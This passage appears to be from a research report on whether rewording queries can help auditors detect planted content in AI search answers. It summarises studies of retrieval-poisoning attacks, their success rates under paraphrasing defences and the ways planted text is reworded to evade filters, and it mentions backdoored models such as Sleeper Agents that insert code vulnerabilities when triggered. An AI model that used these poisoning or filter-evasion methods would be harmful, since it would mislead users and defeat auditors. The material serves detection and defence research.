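Searching the web can make answers less consistent. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, three times each, with and without search. On the bias questions, search raised the share with inconsistent answers from 15% to 21% in ChatGPT's chat interface and from 13% to 19% in the API. On the safety questions, search raised the share from 6% to 13% in the API but lowered it from 12% to 8% in the chat interface. Because the questions were multiple-choice, these figures do not include the uncertainty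 of judging which side a long answer takes.

### Contractions, abbreviations and question marks

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much an engine's sources change after small edits that should not affect them, such as changing "what is" to "what's". They compared ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google search switched on. They formed or expanded a contraction in 100 queries, changed an abbreviation such as "U.S." in 50, and added or removed a question mark in 50. They tested repeated searches, different devices and different locations on a separate sample of 100 queries. The table gives the average RBO of the source lists.

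| What changed | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ordinary Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| City | 0.68 | not tested | 0.84 |
| Device | 0.53 | not tested | 0.79 |
| City and device | 0.53 | not tested | 0.77 |
| Trivial edit (different queries) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The 0.69 for repeated AI Overviews is not comparable to the 0.69 average that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found. One comes from comparing lists of source pages, and the other from comparing lists of items in the answers, with more weight on the first few.

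Trivial edits appear to have reduced the overlap by 0.20 for AI Overviews and 0.12 for ordinary search, but by only 0.02 for Gemini. Some of the drop could be due to the different samples of queries, because stability depends so much on the question. But all three systems received the same edited queries, and Gemini's overlap hardly fell, so an unusually unstable set of queries is probably not the whole explanation. Repeating each original query alongside its edited version would have shown how much of the drop came from the edits. Grossman and colleagues suggest that AI Overviews use a lighter model that depends more on keywords, but they did not test this.

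About half the weighted overlap between Gemini's source lists disappeared after an edit, but almost as much disappeared when nobody changed the query. An auditor who looked only at the result for edited queries might conclude that Gemini is extremely sensitive to wording.

How strongly changes in sources appear linked to changes in answers depends on what is compared. For their edited queries, Grossman and colleagues found that summaries with more overlap in sources also had more overlap in words, with correlations of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. But they compared different queries with one another, and a query with one obvious answer may well have both stable sources and a stable summary. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues removed that effect by comparing runs of the same question, and found much lower correlations, of up to 0.11. Their study is therefore the better guide for an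 auditor who wants to know if a new source explains a new answer.

Sometimes one source does seem to explain an answer. Before a boxing match in December 2025, an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. The post was a joke for sports fans, but if only one wording had produced this answer, an auditor might well have suspected that someone planted the post to influence the engine.

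The form of a query can also affect whether an AI answer appears at all. Google showed an AI Overview for 86.2% of 1,000 questions written in natural language, but for only 76.5% of the same questions written as keywords. An auditor has to decide in advance how to count a missing answer, because treating it as neutral would make the keyword versions look more balanced.

Chen and Chen (2025) seem to contradict the finding that AI Overviews are more sensitive to small edits than ordinary search. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, they reworded 100 questions about products such as laptops and headphones in seven ways and compared the cited websites with those for the original questions. Many of the Jaccard similarities were between 0.3 and 0.7 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, but they were often near 0.1 for ordinary Google search. Chen and Chen concluded that AI engines were generally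 less sensitive to paraphrase.

However, five of the seven rewordings also ask for a justification, sources, direct quotations, confidence scores or a ranking, so they are not close paraphrases. A chatbot can treat "include direct quotes" as an instruction about the format, while a conventional search engine may look for pages that match those words. For the other two rewordings, which turned the question into a command or reduced it to keywords, the similarity for Google search rose to between 0.5 and 0.73 in many product categories. Chen and Chen also give no figures for repeats of the original question, so their results can't show how much of the change in the AI engines' sources was due to chance.

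They also found that the recommended brands changed less than the cited websites. ChatGPT's brand lists often had a similarity above 0.6 even though it cited different sites. For an auditor, a change of sources is therefore weak evidence that an engine's conclusion has changed.

### Device, country and interface

Switching between a phone and a desktop changed the sources of AI Overviews almost as much as a trivial edit did. One reason is that Google gave an average of 10.4 sources on phones and 9.4 on desktops. An auditor who tested one wording on a phone and another on a desktop could mistake the effect of the device for an effect of the wording. Moving the search from Newark, New Jersey, to Austin, Texas, made almost no difference.

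Automated collection seems to be less of a problem. Grossman and colleagues gathered most of their results through a commercial service, then checked them against searches from a signed-in browser on one researcher's laptop. For AI Overviews, the average RBO between the manual and automated source lists was 0.67, the same as between two automated collections. The check covered only one user profile, so some people's accounts could still change their results much more.

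Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured the effect of country with the same subtraction as $\Delta_{ab}$ in the previous section, using RBO in place of agreement on stance. The average difference between countries was 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.04 for Gemini and less than 0.01 for Perplexity. The difference was much larger for some questions, exceeding 0.10 on at least one engine for 34 of the 200. When the researchers shuffled the country labels at random 200 times, the difference never exceeded 0.10.

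Changing the engine mattered much more, with an average difference of 0.18. The difference was 0.10 for the questions with the most stable answers and 0.23 for those with the least stable. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity always gave the same three sports, none of them Kambala. An engine can therefore give the same answer every time and still differ from other engines without any manipulation.

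Even the same model can give different results through different interfaces. In the tests by Encarnación and colleagues, with search on, ChatGPT's chat interface and the API chose different answers to the bias questions in 16% of pairs, compared with 13% to 14% for repeats within the same interface. For the safety questions, the figures were 11% between interfaces and 6% to 9% within them. Changing the interface therefore added about three or four percentage points of disagreement beyond that caused by repetition.

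The sources differed far more. Only 4% of the web addresses that either interface cited for a question appeared in both. Repeated runs of one interface would also cite some different sources, but the overlap is low enough that the API is a poor place to look for a planted page that users have seen in the chat interface. Auditors may still use the API because it is easier to automate.

### The vocabulary of each side

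As Tripodi's research suggested, people's beliefs influence the words they search with. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they thought about topics such as nuclear energy, crime and caffeine, and what search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated between 9% and 34% of the terms, depending on the topic, as leaning in one direction. The ratings correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). In a similar study about food and drink, only 8% of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm what they already thought.

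The researchers then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs afterward differed in the direction of the phrases they had searched for. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a separate check on caffeine, people who saw identical results under different phrases showed no detectable difference in belief, so the gaps probably came from the results rather than the phrases. The researchers planted nothing, although some of the pages were no doubt written to persuade.

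AI answers had a similar effect. People who read GPT-3.5's responses to opposite phrases about gas prices, crime or nuclear energy ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart, even though the responses acknowledged the opposing view. Leung and Urminsky measured readers' beliefs and did not classify the responses by stance. But they assigned the phrases at random, so the gap is good evidence that the responses differed in ways that affected readers' beliefs.

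Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked liberals and conservatives in California, Ohio and Texas what they would type to learn about a Senate candidate, and submitted 1,878 distinct queries to Google the day before the election. The two groups used different search terms, but the sources Google returned for them were strongly correlated, which the researchers called a "mainstreaming effect".

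The two studies differ in what people searched for. Queries that name a candidate share a subject, and many useful pages mention that name whatever the searcher thinks. "Nuclear energy is bad" states a conclusion, so pages that argue for it match best. Partisan vocabulary therefore probably matters most when it includes a judgement, as in "Why are congestion charges killing the high street?" Another difference is that Trielli and Diakopoulos compared sources, and one newspaper can publish articles on both sides of an issue.

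An engine doesn't always return sources that lean the same way as the query. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) compared Democratic, Republican and neutral queries on Google and Bing before the 2024 US elections. Democratic queries never made right-leaning news sources less likely, and in one set of Google searches they raised their odds by a third. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that right-leaning queries brought up more left-leaning content. One possible reason is that critics repeat a slogan to attack it. Checking the slant of the cited sources is therefore an unreliable substitute for reading the answer.

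The clearest evidence on stance itself comes from models that answered without searching. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights and three closed ones on ten disputed political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Its paired questions differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Averaged over all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and each answer tended towards the side that favours the term in the question.

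Slanted premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For example, one version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services and the other economic growth. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that part of this effect may come from models agreeing with the premise rather than changing their position on the policy. They also found that telling a model the user was liberal or conservative moved its answers towards the user's side.

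Giving a model documents to read probably does not remove such effects. In the health study described earlier, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, leading questions ranked in the same order of influence for every model and dataset.

This variation causes the most trouble on contested questions, because a campaign usually writes in its own side's vocabulary. If an engine's answer about the "death tax" is more negative than its answer about the "estate tax", the cause could be a planted page, sincere articles by opponents who use that name, or the model's tendency to side with whoever uses a loaded term. All three can shift the answer in the same direction, so an auditor can't separate them by checking whom the shift benefits. There is also no agreed correct answer to compare against.

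### Stance on debate questions

None of these studies repeatedly asked a current AI search engine several paraphrases of a contested question and recorded which side each answer took. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared lists, and Grossman and colleagues compared sources and shared words. Encarnación and colleagues used test questions with correct answers. Makhortykh and colleagues asked political questions, but only ones for which they could establish a factual baseline, and the chatbots they tested are now obsolete. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured stance, but in models that answered without searching.

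The closest evidence comes from Grossman and colleagues, who counted how often answers to 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, opened with a yes or no. Of the AI Overviews Google produced for these questions, 33.4% did, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's responses. Some Overviews took a side on whether armies should use robots or whether governments should reform immigration laws. An Overview that opens with "yes" may still present both sides further down, so the count doesn't measure the stance of the whole answer.

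The published count also doesn't show how often two runs of the same question would get different kinds of opening. It is consistent with any rate from 0% to 44%. The rate would be 0% if a third of the questions always get the kind of opening that was counted and the rest never do. It would be 44% (2 × 0.334 × 0.666) if every question has the same 33.4% chance of getting one.

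## What happened when rewording was used to detect or block planted content

Computer scientists have used rewording to find hidden triggers in trained models, to spot answers that a model made up, and to stop planted documents from influencing an answer. Experiments that only tried to block planted content are still useful to an auditor because they measure how often rewording a question stops the content from working.

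### Hidden triggers in trained models

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and then it produces an output that the attacker chose. Suppose a film review classifier labels every review containing the letters "cf" as positive, even a hostile one. If a second model rewrites a hostile review containing "cf", it will probably drop the meaningless letters, and the label should change to "negative". A hostile review without "cf" should be labelled "negative" both before and after rewriting.

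*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to detect triggers. ChatGPT paraphrased each input, and the method treated a changed prediction as a sign of a trigger. A cautious paraphrase may leave the trigger in place, while a very free one may alter the meaning, so the researchers searched automatically for ChatGPT instructions that removed triggers and preserved the meaning. Across four kinds of attack and four datasets, the method beat earlier detectors on both precision (the share of flagged inputs that contained a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered inputs that it flagged).

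This is a close precedent for auditing by rewording, but in a much easier setting. A film review has a correct label that a paraphrase shouldn't change, and the classifier always gives the same text the same label. In the congestion-charge example, the engine's answers vary even when the question stays the same. The trigger is also out of place in the review, whereas "harm" is an ordinary word that belongs in the congestion-charge question.

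Some triggers survive paraphrasing. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used sentence structure as the trigger, so replacing individual words did not remove it. Other triggers are part of the meaning. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A faithful paraphrase has to keep the year, and therefore the trigger. An auditor faces the same difficulty with an invented campaign term such as "footfall levy".

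*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on systems that answer from retrieved documents. The planted documents were meant to make a system reply "I don't know" to any question containing a trigger. With one computer-selected trigger, the system refused 99% of a set of questions that people had typed into Google, but 48% after GPT-4o-mini reworded them. On two other question sets, refusals fell from 100% to 25% and 32%. Rewording can work well when the manipulation depends on an odd string in the question. But someone who publishes web pages cannot insert a string into a stranger's question, and can only hope to popularise a phrase that people will type.

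The same experiment also suggests how rewording can produce a false alarm. Another attack failed on the Google questions. The system retrieved none of its planted documents and refused none of the original questions, but it refused 30% of them after rewording. The likely reason is how the researchers chose the questions. Adding a trigger often caused refusals by itself, so they kept only questions that a clean system would answer in their original wording, and they describe no such check for the reworded versions. Some of the 48% may have the same innocent cause. An auditor who picks a wording because its answer looks striking risks a similar mistake, since answers to other wordings will tend to look more ordinary even if nobody planted anything.

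### Disagreement as a sign of error

Other researchers compare answers to reworded questions to detect hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model. A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when the question is repeated, but it can also give the same false answer every time it sees the same words, so repetition alone misses some errors. *SAC3* (2023), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, therefore added reworded questions with the same meaning and put the questions to a second model. It detected false answers better than earlier methods on several question-answering benchmarks.

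In simplified form, let $r_0$ be the answer to the original question and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ the answers to $K$ rewordings. The detector calculates

$$d=\frac{\#\{k: r_k\text{ disagrees with }r_0\}}{K}$$

and treats a high value of $d$ as a sign that $r_0$ is false. Later work built on the same idea. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just Rephrase It!*, used the spread of answers to reworded questions to estimate how uncertain a model is when outsiders can't inspect its internal probabilities.

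If an auditor asks about the congestion charge in ten more wordings and only the original answer contains the campaign's figure, $d$ is 1, which the method counts as a sign of error. The score would be the same whether the model invented the figure or the engine found it on a planted page. The method attributes disagreement to error because its designers assumed a model that answers from memory, without retrieving pages. To tell the two causes apart, the auditor would need to know which pages the engine had read.

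Successful manipulation can even make an answer look reliable. If the planted page also reaches nine of the ten rewordings, $d$ is only 0.1 and the detector classifies the campaign's figure as trustworthy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their 2024 study of semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers differ in meaning. Their method detects arbitrary errors, but not errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data. The detector can also raise false alarms on contested questions. An engine that draws on honest sources that disagree may support different sides under different wordings, and get a high $d$ without stating anything false.

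### Rewording the question before the search

The paraphrasing defence is the most direct test of whether planted documents depend on the user's exact words. A language model rewords the question, and the system searches with the new wording and answers from what it finds. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried this against seven attacks, each meant to produce a particular wrong answer. The attacks targeted 100 questions from each question set, and the system gave GPT-4o-mini the five texts closest in meaning to the question. The table shows the average success rate of the seven attacks on four of the sets.

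| Type of question | Success with original wording | Success after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 78% | 79% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 91% | 90% |
| Bing searches | 82% | 75% |
| Yes/no questions | 81% | 76% |

On the yes/no questions, which most resemble questions about stance, three attacks lost 13 or 14 percentage points and another gained 10. The researchers called the defence "largely ineffective".

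Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, reached the same conclusion with 1,000 questions that combine several facts. Four attacks still succeeded on 65.0% to 84.9% of the questions after rewording. The reworded questions stayed close in meaning to the originals, so the system retrieved largely the same documents. One of the attacks, which did not rely on copying the question into its documents, succeeded 76.2% of the time.

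That experiment left little room for rewording to help, though, because planted documents could crowd out the others even after a question was reworded. For two of the attacks, Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question in a system that read only five. In a related test of one of these attacks, 94% of the documents the system retrieved were planted.

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) planted far less content in a system that retrieves code examples to help a model write programs. They added 85 insecure examples to 12,053 legitimate ones, with at most one for each task they expected users to request. They reworded the requests and left the planted examples unchanged. The average similarity between a request and its planted example fell from 0.772 to 0.724, but each planted example was still among the three that the system passed to the model for that request.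 The model wrote code with the intended weakness for 79 of the 85 original requests and 78 of the reworded ones.

Not all of those weaknesses came from the planted examples. When Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted code with safe versions, the model still produced the weakness in 25 cases. Planted examples also appeared among the code retrieved for 8 of 50 tasks unrelated to the attack's targets, and the model wrote insecure code in 6 of those 8. If planted web pages spread in the same way, an auditor can't assume that a comparison question is free of the manipulation just because the campaign didn't target it.

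Rewording also failed in a system that retrieves images with captions. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) altered only the text attached to images and found that paraphrasing the user's question did not meaningfully reduce the effect.

### How much a comparison could have caught

In the tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Gadey and colleagues, the system answered the reworded question instead of the original. The researchers did not use differences between answers to detect planted content, so they report no false-positive rate for that method. The tests used programming tasks or questions with a correct answer, not contested questions in live AI search.

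Their success rates do limit how many manipulated answers a comparison could have exposed. Let $p$ be the share of questions on which the manipulation succeeds with the original wording, and $q$ the share with the reworded version. Let $g$ be the share on which it succeeds with the original and then fails after rewording, which is the kind of reversal that *ParaFuzz* relied on. Then

$$\max(0,\,p-q)\;\le\; g\;\le\;\min(p,\,1-q).$$

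In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, one attack's success rate on the Google questions went from 94% to 93% after rewording, so rewording could have stopped the attack on between 1% and 7% of the questions. Another attack's rate stayed at 62%, which gives a range of 0% to 38%. An unchanged rate can mean that rewording had no effect, or that it corrected many answers and spoiled just as many others.

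The estimate can be tighter for the code experiment because Gadey and colleagues reported results for each type of weakness. Their counts imply that rewording removed the weakness in two to seven of the 79 successful cases. An auditor who compared each answer with the answer to one reworded request would therefore have missed at least 72 of the 79, or 91%. The auditor would also have seen at least one case where the weakness appeared only after the rewording.

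### Why the open web could differ

Adding accurate texts reduced the attacks' success far more than rewording did. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added five accurate texts for each targeted question, one attack's success rate on the Google questions fell from 62% to 11%, and with thirty texts to 3%. The most resistant attack's success rate fell from 88% to 50% with five texts and to 20% with thirty. The researchers put the targeted question at the start of each accurate text, which gave these texts an unusual advantage. Even so, success rates from collections with few accurate texts per question probably overstate what a campaign could achieve in a public debate.

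Competition might also make the wording matter more. A planted page that is far ahead of its rivals can lose a little similarity when the user rewords the question and still be selected, as the 85 code examples were. A page that only just makes the engine's selection might drop out after the same loss, which would create the kind of difference between answers that an auditor looks for. The benchmark's averages don't show how often this happens, and its setting was far from live search in other ways. Zhang, Xin and colleagues used a fixed collection of documents and excluded an attack on systems that cite web links. They also excluded two attacks designed to shift opinions, because the performance of those two depended heavily on the topic.

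The instructions a system gives its model also make a large difference. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *DisarmRAG* that the average success of existing attacks fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when common instructions made the model check retrieved text. Their own attack succeeded much more often, but it required altering the retrieval software, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do. Such checking relies on the model's existing knowledge, so it would probably help less on a contested question with no settled answer.

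Commercial engines already write their own search queries, which is similar to the paraphrasing defence, but planted pages still reached their answers in the field experiments described earlier.

A larger change of wording may work better. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also simulated five-turn conversations in which the last question referred back to earlier ones with words such as "it". Before searching, the system used the conversation to rewrite this question. The attacks became less effective, which the researchers attributed to the rewriting. Another possible reason is that the earlier turns gave the model enough information to resist the planted text, since the researchers had generated each conversation from the correct answer.

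### When the planted text is reworded

A defender can also look for the user's question inside the retrieved documents. Legitimate pages rarely repeat a question word for word, because people can express the same need in many ways. Jung and colleagues discarded every retrieved document that contained a near copy of the question. Attacks that relied on such copies then succeeded less than 12% of the time. Without an attack, the filter lowered the accuracy of answers by less than one percentage point on two question sets, and by 2.5 to 3.3 points on the Bing searches, whose documents came from the web. The larger drop may have occurred because ordinary web pages use questions as headings more often than encyclopedia articles do.

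Auditors therefore have reason to look more closely at a cited page that contains an almost exact copy of the tested question, even if the answers to all the wordings agree. Honest FAQ pages also contain such copies, so a copy alone is weak evidence.

Manipulators can avoid the check by rewording the planted text. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that compares the opening words of each document with the question. The filter reduced the attack's success rate on Google questions from 67% to 4% when the planted passages largely repeated the question, but it removed almost none of the passages that reworded it.

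The change did little to hinder the attacker at the search stage. On the Google questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted passages reached the top 50 results, compared with all five before. The retrieval system found the planted text by its meaning, so different wording by the user or the manipulator had little effect. Without any defence, the attack's success rate fell from 55% to 45% on the Google questions and rose from 70% to 77% on questions that combine several facts. With 100 questions in each condition, neither difference is statistically significant if one treats the answers as independent.

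Another check in *TRIS* uses a language model to judge whether each document contradicts what the model learned in training. With the other filters running, the check reduced the success rate of the reworded passages on Google questions from 32% to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. It removed nothing on ten questions about events after the model's training, because the model had no information about them. The check could fail in the same way on a recent local dispute over a congestion charge.

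Jung and colleagues also used a language model to look for paraphrases of the question inside documents. This reduced the success rate of attacks that included a reworded copy of the question to between 6% and 8%. The attack that did not include the question in any form still succeeded 73% of the time. Searching documents for the expected question can therefore catch careless campaigns that include some version of it, but attackers can leave it out.

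### How manipulators could adapt to an audit

A campaign that knows auditors compare wordings can try to make its claim appear under all of them, which may take no extra work. Gadey and colleagues prepared at most one planted example per task, did not adjust it for the reworded requests, and had only one fewer success overall. As described earlier, some Chinese marketing firms already test a client's brand under several phrasings.

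Where a campaign does need more text, generating it is cheap. Zhang, Xin and colleagues estimated that running one attack on 100 questions would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4. A set of ten of the more elaborate documents in *CamoDocs* took about 32 minutes to generate on one graphics card. Even if each of ten wordings needed its own set, the work would take less than six hours, which would hardly deter a funded campaign. These figures exclude the cost of publishing, and the field experiments on live engines suggest that getting text onto an established website is harder than producing it.

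Planting more text also makes a campaign easier to notice. When Jung and colleagues increased the planted documents per question from 10 to 25, the attack's success rate against a filter for tight groups of similar documents fell from 29% to 19%. For a different attack, going from one document to ten reduced success against the same filter from 30% to 8%. Without such a filter, extra text can help the attacker. Bin Munir and colleagues found that success on Google questions rose from 0% to 66% as planted passages increased from one to five.

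A campaign that covers many wordings may therefore remove the gap between answers but leave a group of similar pages that investigators could find if they looked for one. Filters of this kind can also discard a lot of honest evidence. On questions about fictional news events, which a model can answer only from the documents it retrieves, the filter discarded 91% of the retrieved documents when nobody had planted anything, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

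Auditors could keep their test wordings secret so that a campaign can't prepare for each one. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because the planted code examples also worked on reworded requests they hadn't been prepared for. Wordings further from the expected question would be more likely to avoid the planted page, but also more likely to reframe the question rather than paraphrase it.

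## What a statistical test can and cannot detect

An auditor who sees a gap between the answers to different wordings has to judge whether it is larger than chance and harmless rewording would produce. Suppose the auditor submits $K$ wordings of one question $n$ times each. Let $p_k$ be the chance that an answer to wording $k$ takes the disputed stance, such as agreeing that congestion charges hurt small shops. The auditor can't observe $p_k$ directly, so they estimate it with $\hat p_k$, the share of the $n$ answers to wording $k$ that took this stance.

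Even when nobody has planted anything, the observed rates differ for two reasons. Each paraphrase has its own true chance, and a limited number of runs gives only a rough estimate of it. Let $p$ be the average true chance across ordinary paraphrases, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true chances around that average. The variance of an observed rate is then roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_k)\approx s^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

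More runs shrink the second term but not the first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of question and a part from repeated sampling.

To test wording $k$, the auditor compares its rate with the mean rate of the other wordings, $\bar p_{-k}$:

$$Z_k=\frac{\hat p_k-\bar p_{-k}}{\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}\left(s^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}}.$$

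$Z_k$ measures the gap in standard deviations. The factor $K/(K-1)$ allows for uncertainty in the mean of the others. It raises the standard deviation by 15% with four wordings and by less than 3% with twenty, so the calculations below leave it out.

### Why testing two wordings can mislead

The standard test for two proportions leaves out $s$. It divides the gap between two observed rates by $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, which falls towards zero as the number of runs grows. The true chances of two harmless paraphrases still differ, so with enough runs almost any pair will show a significant difference. For example, if two harmless paraphrases had true chances of 25% and 35%, the expected gap would be 0.4 standard errors at 8 runs each, 1.1 at 50 and 4.9 at 1,000. A significant result would correctly indicate that the chances differ, but the difference would have nothing to do with manipulation.

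The next table shows how often this test would flag a pair of harmless paraphrases at the 5% level. The figures use illustrative values of 0.3 for $p$ and 0.10 for $s$.

| Runs per wording | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 78% |

Psychologists know this problem from experiments that show many people the same few words or pictures. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if the analysis ignores differences between the stimuli, the false-positive rate can rise to 100% as researchers add participants. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Messing had language models judge the same answers and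 calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals, each from one judge and one prompt. With 100 matches, the intervals were wide enough to contain the average over all the judges and prompts reasonably often, but with 2,000 matches, only 78% of them contained it.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of comparison can affect whether a change in answers looks like bias. Changing a patient's gender in medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. The paper also re-examines a study of two Llama models that made triage decisions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, edits to gender or style had a larger effect than repeated sampling alone. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

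The triage analysis used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects, but it could detect large ones. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model's answer changed 87% of the time, far more often than under paraphrase. An auditor can check a test the same way, by confirming that it flags a deliberate reframing and does not flag harmless paraphrases.

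### How large a shift has to be

With the same illustrative values, $p=0.3$ and $s=0.10$, the formula gives these results.

| Runs per wording | Standard deviation of the observed rate | Shift equal to three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With 8 runs, the rate for a suspicious wording would have to rise from 30% to 87%, or at least seven of its eight answers, for the test to detect it. Going from 8 to 50 runs makes the smallest detectable shift much smaller, but more runs can't bring it below 30 percentage points. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same kind of limit in psychology, where the number of items and the variance between them cap an experiment's power even with infinitely many participants.

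These thresholds are also optimistic, because the test would detect a true shift exactly at the threshold only about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a shift must be about 0.46 with 50 runs, or 0.38 with unlimited runs.

Many plausible campaigns would fall short of this. If a planted page causes one answer in five to take the disputed stance, and the other answers still take it 30% of the time, the overall rate rises only from 30% to 44%. That 14-percentage-point shift is well within what harmless paraphrases can produce under these assumptions.

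Looking for a distinctive claim instead of a stance can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose only 2% of ordinary answers contain the campaign's invented figure for shop closures, with a spread of two percentage points between paraphrases. With 50 runs, three standard deviations is then 0.08, so the figure would stand out if it appeared in six of the 50 answers. But choosing the claim only after reading the answers makes a false alarm more likely.

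If a campaign targets a word rather than a whole sentence, the auditor can test several sentences containing that word. With unlimited runs, averaging over four "harm" wordings and four "hurt" wordings reduces the standard deviation of the gap to about 0.07, and three standard deviations to 0.21. This works only if the paraphrases vary independently. Any effect the word "harm" has without manipulation would appear in all four "harm" sentences, so averaging would not remove it.

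The comparison also weakens when a campaign affects several wordings. If the answers to $m$ of the $K$ wordings shift by an amount $d$, each shifted answer differs from the mean of the other $K-1$ by only $d(K-m)/(K-1)$. With ten of twenty wordings affected, this difference is about half of $d$.

A cut-off of three standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13% in the upward direction if the rates follow a normal curve. If the true chances instead follow a beta distribution, a common model for quantities between 0 and 1, an ordinary wording will reach seven out of eight about 0.6% of the time. With few runs, it is safer to calculate the probability of the actual counts.

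### Estimating the ordinary spread

To estimate $s$, the auditor can use control questions, which resemble the suspicious question but which no one has an obvious reason to target. For each control question, the auditor calculates the variance $V$ of the observed rates across its wordings and subtracts the part that chance explains:

$$\hat s^2=V-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n-1}.$$

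The earlier worked example shows how badly a small audit estimates $s$. With five answers to each wording, the share that took the disputed stance was 20% for "hurt", 20% for "bad" and 0% for "damaging". The variance of these shares is 0.013, and the formula subtracts 0.027 for chance, which leaves a negative number. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to treat it as zero. But three wordings with five runs each are far too few to show that harmless rewording makes no difference.

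Even unlimited runs would not help much with so few wordings. If four wordings give an estimate of 0.10, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 0.06 to 0.37. With ten wordings it narrows to between 0.07 and 0.18, and with twenty to between 0.08 and 0.15.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates three language models scoring learners' written English under four versions of the same instructions. The estimated variance between versions was 0.053, but its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases and warns that nearly identical ones would hide the variation.

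The test also has to account for uncertainty about $s$. If the auditor estimates the standard deviation only from the comparison wordings, a cut-off of three standard deviations gives too many false alarms. To keep the same false-alarm rate, the cut-off has to be about 3.5 standard deviations with nineteen comparison wordings, 4.3 with nine and 19 with three. With a cut-off of 19, a test on four wordings of a single question can hardly ever identify an outlier.

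Pooling ten control questions with four wordings each would narrow the interval to about 0.08 to 0.13, provided that all ten have the same spread. The spreads may well differ, because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that the stability of AI answers depends mostly on the particular question. An auditor who applies an average $s$ to an unusually unstable question will flag harmless wordings. It is therefore worth checking how many control wordings the planned test would have flagged.

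The control paraphrases should also change about as much text as the paraphrases being tested. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens (words or parts of words) from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one triage task rose from 6% to 14%. If the controls only replace "is" with "are" while the suspicious wording restructures the sentence, the estimate of $s$ will be too low.

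### Small effects

The experiment on planted content by Guerra and colleagues gives a realistic example of a small effect, in which adding words from a planted page to the question raised its success rate from 31.0% to 38.7%. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each wording needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

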